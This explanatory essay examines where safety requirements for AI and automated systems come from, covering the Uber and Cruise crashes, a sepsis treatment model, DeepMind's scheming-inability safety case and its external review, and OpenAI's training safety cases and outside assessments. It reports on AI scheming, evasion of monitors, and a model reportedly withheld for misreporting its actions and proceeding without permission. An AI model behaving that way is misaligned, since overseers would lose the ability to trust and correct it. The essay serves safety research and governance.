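The length of safety cases makes them hard for outside reviewers to assess. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may end up checking its presentation instead of its reasoning. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether large language models could take over some of the work. They wrote established review criteria as formal rules, put these into instructions for four models, and had the models review safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1's reviews scored highest for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, followed by GPT-4.1's, then those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models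 found some real problems, but they also invented others, and some of their comments were too general to be useful. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method by replacing the human experts with language models. In the original method, experts estimate a probability separately, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Using language models lets other people repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is rarely possible with a human panel. But an estimate can be repeatable and still be wrong. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have worked on different systems.

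## What happens when the outside requirement is missing, guessed or added late?

AMLAS assumes, under A1.1, that somebody has already worked out what the component must do for the system to be safe. In some projects nobody has done this, in others a supplier has to guess the requirement before the system exists, and in others a team adds it to a model it has already trained. Two road accidents, a procedure in ISO 26262 and a study of sepsis treatment show what can happen in these cases.

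### Missing: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could still predict from the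 person's movement that they would cross if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
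| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was still about 107 metres away, but the software erased the record of her movement each time it changed her classification. At 20 metres a second, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. It was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped in time if it had started braking then, but the software predicted that she would ride along the next lane.

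The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for one second. Uber's developers had added this pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. They expected the operator to take over, but the software gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, so it did not brake hard to reduce the force of this one. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

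The NTSB writes in its account of the facts that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Its broader formal finding was that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limitations, including its inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path.

Uber already knew that its cars would meet jaywalkers. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the people who designed the path prediction had not included crossing the road outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. The requirement to account for jaywalkers could have come from elsewhere in the same company.

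The NTSB did not name this gap as the probable cause. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, with the same software. The NTSB also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's procedures for assessing risk were inadequate.
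- Uber supervised its operators poorly and did little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.
- The pedestrian, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed away from a crossing.
- Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee tests of automated vehicles.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. After the crash, it reversed both decisions. It also changed the software to allow for jaywalkers, keep an object's earlier positions and brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the collision. Because Uber made several changes at once, the simulation cannot show how much the allowance for jaywalkers contributed.

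### A robotaxi that moved after the collision

The role of requirements is harder to judge in an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This time it mistook a frontal impact for one from the side. According to Cruise's published summary of an analysis it commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

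On this account, Cruise had a suitable requirement for frontal collisions, but the software failed to recognise one. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the same analysis to argue more broadly that after a collision a taxi should wait for remote staff, and should not move until it is clear where everybody nearby is. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The taxi had braked because something that might be a person was in the road ahead, yet the design let it drive on without establishing where that person was. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

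Such a rule would have kept the taxi still even though the software misjudged the impact. This supports the view that a safety requirement was missing, but Koopman proposed the rule with hindsight. The commissioned reports do not cover safety engineering, and parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out, so they do not show whether anyone at Cruise had considered such a rule. Koopman does quote employees who dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

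He also criticises the taxi's behaviour before the accident. While the woman was crossing its lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned component correctly predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation of California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to reduce speed or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Even a perfect score for predicting where pedestrians will go would not show that a car leaves enough room in case something unexpected happens.

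The recall covered 950 vehicles and changed only how the software responded after a collision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened its investigation into whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. It closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

### Guessed: components built before their system

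Suppliers often develop a chip or software before any carmaker has ordered it. ISO 26262 allows this and calls the product a "safety element out of context". The supplier does not know which vehicle the part will go into, so it writes down assumptions about what the vehicle's safety engineers will require of the part and how the rest of the vehicle will behave. It then develops and tests the part against these assumed requirements.

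The carmaker, as the integrator, still has to analyse the hazards of its own vehicle, derive the real requirements and compare them with the supplier's assumptions. If they do not match, the carmaker can change the vehicle, ask the supplier to change the part, or show that the difference does not affect safety. Until somebody has made this comparison, the supplier's safety case depends on its assumptions, just as an AMLAS case depends on A1.1.

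Suppose a supplier sells a pedestrian detector to the makers of a small car and a city bus. The supplier assumes that the detector must find pedestrians from 30 metres away, based on a vehicle that travels at up to 50 km/h, starts to brake within half a second of a detection, and brakes at 6 m/s² or more. Such a vehicle needs 23 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 7 metres. The bus brakes gently because many of its passengers are standing.

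| | Supplier's assumption | Small car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Delay before braking | No more than 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Braking | At least 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Resulting stopping distance | 23 metres | 21 metres | 39 metres |

The braking assumption fails for the bus, as it would for the tram in the earlier example. If the detector finds a pedestrian at exactly 30 metres, as the supplier promised, the bus still hits the person at about 27 km/h.

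To fix this, the bus maker could limit the bus to 43 km/h, order a detector with a range of at least 40 metres, or let the bus brake at 4.2 m/s² in an emergency. The last option would still violate the supplier's assumption, but the supplier's margin would let the bus stop just within 30 metres. The bus maker can work this out only if the supplier has explained where the 6 m/s² comes from, so the supplier needs to provide its reasoning along with its list of assumptions.

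The procedure also depends on the supplier knowing what it has assumed. Suppose all of its training images came from cameras 1.4 metres above the road, but the bus's camera is mounted at 2.5 metres. The detector may perform worse from the higher angle. If nobody at the supplier thought about camera height, it will not be on the list of assumptions, and the bus maker will have no reason to check it. Developers of conventional software overlook assumptions too, but a learned component also picks up assumptions from its data that nobody chose. The developer of a general-purpose model knows less about its users than a supplier of car parts does, since the supplier at least knows that its customers make vehicles.

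### Added late: the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician learned to dose fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, from the hospital records of patients with sepsis. Its developers gave it a reward if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and a negative reward if the patient had died. The model had already been trained when Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined which of its decisions would be hazardous, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The group included developers of the original model and safety researchers from York.

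Doctors have no agreed standard for these doses and no good simulator for finding safe limits. Festor and colleagues therefore used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, which cover too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often the situation for each decision arose at 984,269 decision points in the records, and how often the clinicians made the hazardous choice. Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury.

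| Situation | Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often clinicians made this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| B: blood pressure above 95 | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C: blood pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the large veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D: blood pressure of 75 or more, with signs of excess fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

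The original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians made in situations A, B and D. In C the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then trained a new version, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision.

| Who chose the treatment | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
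| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% fewer |

After retraining with the late requirement, the model recommended only about 6% fewer hazardous decisions than the original. A penalty discourages a decision without ruling it out, because the model can still recommend it when the predicted benefit to the patient outweighs the penalty. A separate check could block the four decisions completely, but it would also block them for the occasional patient who needs one.

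Festor and colleagues chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error, making it large enough to change the model's recommendations. They applied it equally to all four decisions, although one may do far more harm than another. The clinicians listed the hazards, but nobody specified how harmful each was relative to the others or how many hazardous decisions would be acceptable.

The study used records of past treatment, so no patient received a dose because the AI Clinician recommended it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure was 50, the doctor gave nothing and the patient recovered. If the model would have given a vasopressor, the record cannot show whether the drug would have helped or harmed. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after the decisions they had labelled safe or unsafe. They did estimate the value of each treatment policy, and the retrained model scored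 90, against 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. But these scores depend on the reward function, which differed between the two versions of the model.

The counts also come from the training data, so they show that the model responded to the penalty, but not that it would make fewer hazardous decisions in another hospital. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and want further tests in clinical settings. Most of the wider evidence on using AI to guide fluid treatment is also retrospective, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

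### When the supplied requirement is wrong

These cases are good evidence that requirements have to come from outside the model. Uber's software could not learn from its own classifications that people cross roads wherever they like, and no test of the detector on the bus would show how gently the bus brakes. The cases are weaker evidence that requirements have to come from another organisation. Uber had the knowledge it needed, and developers of the AI Clinician helped define its hazards. The best evidence for involving outside bodies is that the NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the Tempe crash.

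Accident reports are also a biased sample, because investigators rarely examine a component that has worked well without written safety requirements. The AI Clinician is a partial counterexample, because its original version did slightly better than the clinicians when judged by rules written after it was trained. But its reward for keeping patients alive still came from people who had decided what the treatment was for.

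A requirement can come from outside and still be harmful. Uber deliberately added its one-second pause to deal with a real problem with false alarms. Cruise's taxis pulled over after many collisions to get out of the traffic, and Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded taxis may have encouraged this. Blocking a street can delay an ambulance, so the demand that taxis clear the road was reasonable, but it conflicted with the safety of a person under the car.

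The rule for situation A in the sepsis study may be wrong too. Clinicians broke it more than half the time, and more often when the patient was less severely ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They acknowledge that the records probably include some dying patients whom doctors had chosen not to treat, and that no clear threshold defines low blood pressure. If the doctors were often right, the rule is too broad. The retrained model, which recommends low doses of vasopressors more often, would then recommend them for some patients who do not need them, and its count of hazardous decisions would still go down.

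## What if the developer of a general-purpose model sets its own criteria?

The developer of a general-purpose model does not build it for one system. People use the same large language model to write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, and they find new uses after its release.

No single system safety process can therefore pass a requirement down to the model. Suppose the model gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers about medicines. In a hospital where a pharmacist checks each answer and catches 99 of every 100 errors, 1 answer in 100,000 puts a patient at risk. When patients ask the model at home, nobody checks, so the figure stays at 1 in 1,000. The hospital could work out an allocated requirement for its own use, but the developer would receive a different one from each customer and none from the patient at home.

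Developers also do not specify in advance what such a model will be able to do. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), they train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. A company that builds a product on the model may not control it either, because its developer can update it without notice.

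Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have nevertheless included safety cases in their policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal. Its definition of "developer" excludes companies that build products on a frontier model. It uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves the acceptable level of risk undefined. In practice, the company that writes the safety case often also decides how much risk is acceptable.

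### DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

In 2025 Mary Phuong and others at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Claims of inability are attractive when nobody knows where people will use a model. If it cannot do something at all, it cannot do it in a hospital or a bank either. The argument has two steps:

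- To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supports the first step with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on simplified tasks.

An outside team of six then reviewed the case (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. Some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

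The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, the method that requires a search for defeaters. Each member first read the case alone and listed concerns. The team then examined the scope and logic of the argument, drew up its own model of the system, and worked out four routes to severe harm in detail. Two members checked every element of the argument, taking one branch each, and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which argue that the safety case does not justify deployment. On Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the confirmation bias of those who had written the case.

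### What counts as severe harm?

The top claim depends on the term "severe harm", which the safety case does not define. In another 2025 paper, Shah and others at DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They said DeepMind should not decide whether a given harm is severe, because this is "the purview of society".

Barrett and colleagues reply that society has reached no consensus, so DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its case covers. They could not review a claim about an undefined property, so they adopted their own definition, based on the literature. Under this definition, harm is severe if a single incident causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

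DeepMind has a point, since its engineers have no more authority than York's to decide how much harm other people should accept. But a developer can leave that decision to society and still write down its working assumption, as an AMLAS team does when it records A1.1. DeepMind gives its readers neither a definition nor an assumption to challenge.

The missing figure affects the argument. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offer two accidents as counter-examples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that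 sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike accident meets the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital's loss falls well short of $1 billion, but both would count if the threshold were $100 million.

DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, not accidents. It would then need evidence that ordinary oversight stops saboteurs more reliably than it stops mistakes. The reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or data to support the claim as written.

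Even a complete definition of severe harm would not be enough for an acceptance criterion, which must also set how often such harm may happen. If an incident that kills 1,000 people has a probability of 1 in 100 a year, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. At 1 in a million, it is one death in 1,000 years. Aviation authorities specify both severity and rate, while the reviewers' figures cover only severity.

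Engineers in other safety-critical industries would normally assess the risks, set targets for reducing them, classify how critical the system is and derive safety requirements. DeepMind did not publish any record of these steps with its paper, and the reviewers do not know whether one exists. Without it, an outsider can see how Gemini scored on the tests but cannot trace why that score would be good enough. Pai's derivation for the aircraft camera made it possible to trace that reasoning.

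The reviewers had to rate the system's criticality themselves, using three factors from ISO 26262, a safety standard for carmakers. Severity was high by definition. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", which might cover a research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. Control was uncertain because a scheming model might evade oversight. The reviewers concluded that the system was highly critical, and that testing the model would not be enough without evidence about how DeepMind develops and supervises it.

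DeepMind itself listed several defeaters but still expected its argument to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk that these defeaters leave or give a reason for accepting that risk. It also did not state what would make the case invalid, even though developers are likely to give later models more of the awareness that the argument assumes is missing, because such awareness makes a model more useful.

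Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it only as research. They also found it unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. Their criticisms are therefore better evidence of what a deployment decision would need than of how DeepMind made its own.

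### The dispute over what a safety case is

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, three researchers at York, think the whole approach has drifted too far from safety engineering. Habli also co-wrote the "4+1" principles. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), examines the work on frontier AI, including the proposal by Buhl and colleagues and an earlier one by Clymer and others. Both proposals justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues object that this justification holds only if the techniques used in those industries carry over too.

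The main technique missing from frontier-AI safety cases is work throughout a system's life. Safety engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Frontier-AI developers mostly write theirs after training, to support a decision about deployment. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions at every stage. Engineers also test an engine by firing birds at it, but a good result would not be enough by itself. Likewise, an AI developer would have to report that tests found nothing dangerous and also explain its choice of training methods, such as how it limited what the model learned about weapons.

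Feakins and colleagues also criticise particular proposals. In one published argument about cyberattacks, no reasoning connects the evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack. Hilton and others imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a more capable and opaque model depends more on the people around it.

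Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to "risk cases", which Clymer and others want reviewers to read alongside the safety case. They reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases anyway. But this does not show that a second document arguing against the safety case is useless, and the counter-cases written for the DeepMind review are similar to such a document. The example of established industries is also weaker evidence than either side assumes, because nobody has measured how many accidents safety cases prevent there.

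In defence of the frontier-AI work, Clymer and others chose to concentrate on deployment, and noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing a training run. Buhl and colleagues also briefly discuss the earlier and later stages. Feakins and colleagues themselves credit this literature with rigorous evaluation methods, which they would like to see included in a fuller safety case.

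Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, give another reason to depart from the older practice. In classical hazard analysis, analysts start from a specification and work out how each part could fail. A general-purpose model has no full specification, and some of its failures appear only when testers use it much as the public will. Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and changing conditions, but think they are not enough by themselves for these models.

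They keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and offer reusable templates for each. Four patterns combine these templates to address recurring problems: risks that developers discover through evaluation, comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, updates to the model, and decisions to accept a risk below some threshold. Developers update the safety case as tests reveal new abilities or failures.

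The pattern for comparisons shows the usefulness and limits of this approach. Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that evaluates tenders. Suppose two officials chose the same winner in 80 of 100 past tenders, and the model agrees with each of them in 82. The model then disagrees with each official less often than they disagree with each other, and we can establish this without knowing which bids were best. But nobody ever certified the officials, and if they and the model all favour large companies, comparing their choices won't reveal it. Somebody also has to decide that "no worse than the officials" is good enough. The pattern for thresholds leaves a similar decision open, because a template can include a place for a threshold without supplying its value.

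The two approaches are partly compatible. Before training begins, a developer can name a hazard, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and decide how much risk to accept. It can then test whether the model has the relevant ability. This would satisfy much of what Feakins and colleagues ask for without assuming that anyone can predict the model's abilities.

The developer's own criteria do not help with a hazard that nobody has thought of. An AMLAS team that discovers such a hazard can report it to the system's safety engineers, but the developer of a general-purpose model has nobody above it to report to and must rely on its own rules.

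### Capability thresholds and safety cases for training

Those rules mostly take the form of capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. The policies' stated purpose is to keep risk at an acceptable level, but each developer writes its own.

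OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

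A capability threshold is more like a safety-integrity level than a limit on risk, because it determines when stricter precautions begin. How much risk is acceptable depends on the meaning of "sufficiently minimize", which OpenAI interprets itself, whereas an international committee set the cut-offs in ISO 26262. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the latest frameworks from five leading developers, including OpenAI, were more complete than before but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

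On 28 September 2026, OpenAI moved closer to what the York researchers want. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unanticipated complexity.

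The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn describes the procedure in detail in an article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers the training itself, the isolated environment in which the model runs, and live monitoring.
2. A colleague writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
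3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A new finding that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

The dissent report gives someone the explicit job of finding defeaters, and the last step sets a condition under which the case stops being valid, which the reviewers had found missing from DeepMind's case. But none of the four steps sets how much risk is acceptable. Three leaders with a veto could each apply a different limit without writing it down. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and leave out deployment,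 the stage that earlier AI safety cases had focused on.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient.

OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A company can therefore apply its own criteria even when this puts it at some disadvantage. It is harder to say whether it would do so for a model that customers badly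 wanted, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision a normal one about a product that would not have served users well.

### Checks and criteria from outside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to some of its internal models and records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's task is the closest to reviewing a safety case. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who quotes the terms at length, a team of six will spend four months on four claims:

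- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce will receive safety case documents and examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

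Critics doubt that these assessors are independent enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and chooses whom they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. In September, Altman had promised access similar to an employee's. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

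In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that staff must be free to work closely with outside experts, and that their own dismissals from OpenAI have made colleagues afraid to do so. All three were safety researchers there, and one co-led its safety case programme. They give one side of a dispute with a former employer, but their concern is relevant because an assessor with limited access depends on employees to point out what the documents omit.

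Even with full access, the four organisations would check claims but not set limits. If Apollo found one attempt at subversion in ten million internal sessions, its third claim would be false, but OpenAI's leaders would still decide whether training could continue.

All the criteria in this table come from outside the model, because people wrote them. They differ in how far removed they are from the model's development and from the company.

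| Criterion | Who sets it | Outside the model's development? | Outside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $1 billion and 100 to 1,000 deaths in the DeepMind review | The reviewers | Yes | Yes, but it does not bind DeepMind |
| OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | OpenAI | Partly: company leaders oversee them | No |
| Approval of a training run | OpenAI's senior reviewers | Partly: the reviewers include heads of research | No |
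| The scope of an embedded assessment | OpenAI and the assessor | Yes | Partly: both have to agree |
| The legal terms "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" | California and the European Union | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row has the force of law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes both terms from the legislation, so OpenAI does not choose which kinds of risk the framework covers. Its processes for assessing and reducing those risks are still OpenAI's own.

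Plans for an outside body to set criteria are at an early stage. Lehane (2026), writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its criteria would come from outside each company but from within the industry, so people who bear the risk without building the models would still need a way to take part in setting them.

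OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Like DeepMind's researchers, it says that society should set these limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores.

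Perplexity can't be compared directly between models that divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model that divides it into three pieces has a perplexity of 10, the cube root of 1,000, while one that divides it into six has a perplexity of about 3.2, the sixth root, although it predicted the passage no better. Perplexity also measures ability rather than harm, so someone would have to work out which value makes a model too dangerous. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

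## If a discipline supplies its own sufficiency criteria, is it only an assurance case?

AMLAS and SACE explain how to argue that a system is safe, but somebody else must decide how safe it has to be. Some engineering disciplines also supply their own sufficiency criterion, a rule that determines when something is enough. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists what developers must achieve before an authority accepts their software. A formula from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, gives the distance that a self-driving car must keep from the car in front.

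A discipline that supplies its own sufficiency criteria may look like an assurance case under another name, because engineers can write almost any safety reasoning as claims, arguments and evidence. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that it needs no requirement from outside because it already defines what counts as enough. The engineers discussed here do not pose the question in these terms, so the distinctions and the dilemma that follow are an interpretation of their work, not an established position in the literature.

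### Three kinds of reduction

"Only an assurance case" can mean several things:

- Reduction in form: engineers can write the discipline's claims as an assurance case.
- Reduction in content: the assurance-case method supplies the discipline's criteria.
- Reduction of the outside requirement: a team that meets the discipline's criteria no longer needs a requirement from outside.

Suppose ladder makers agree that a ladder is strong enough if it holds 150 kilograms for a minute without bending. We can write this as an assurance case, in which the claim is that the ladder is strong enough, the evidence is a test report, and the justification is the makers' rule. But the structure of an assurance case doesn't determine the 150-kilogram threshold. The makers had to find out what people and their tools weigh. They also still need requirements from outside. For example, a firefighter's ladder may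 have to hold two people at once, and the makers can learn this only from the fire service.

A ladder is an easy case, and a more developed discipline might do better.

### Aircraft software: objectives without stated reasons

The objectives in DO-178C depend on the software's level, from A, the strictest, down to E, which has no objectives at all. Several objectives concern structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers derive their tests from the requirements and then check the coverage:

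- At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code at least once.
- At Level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false.
- At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

The simplified rule for the A320's spoilers, for example, requires either weight on both main landing gears or fast-turning wheels. Four tests are enough for Level A coverage of this decision.

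| Test | Left gear above 12 tons | Right gear above 12 tons | Wheels above 72 knots | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay in |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay in |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy |

Test 1 runs the command that deploys the spoilers, and tests 1 and 2 together produce both results. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the right gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels, so each condition changes the result by itself.

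Test 2 matches the landing in Warsaw. The software keeps the spoilers retracted, as its specification requires, so the tester records a pass. A team could therefore meet the strictest coverage objective with a test that reproduces the conditions of the accident without learning anything about the danger.

#### Reconstructing the argument

NASA's Michael Holloway wanted to know what argument lay behind these objectives. Holloway (2012), in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, began with the standard's assumptions and its claims about test coverage. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, reconstructed the complete argument for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They kept to the standard's own wording where they could, did not guess at reasons it leaves out, and finished the argument before they judged it.

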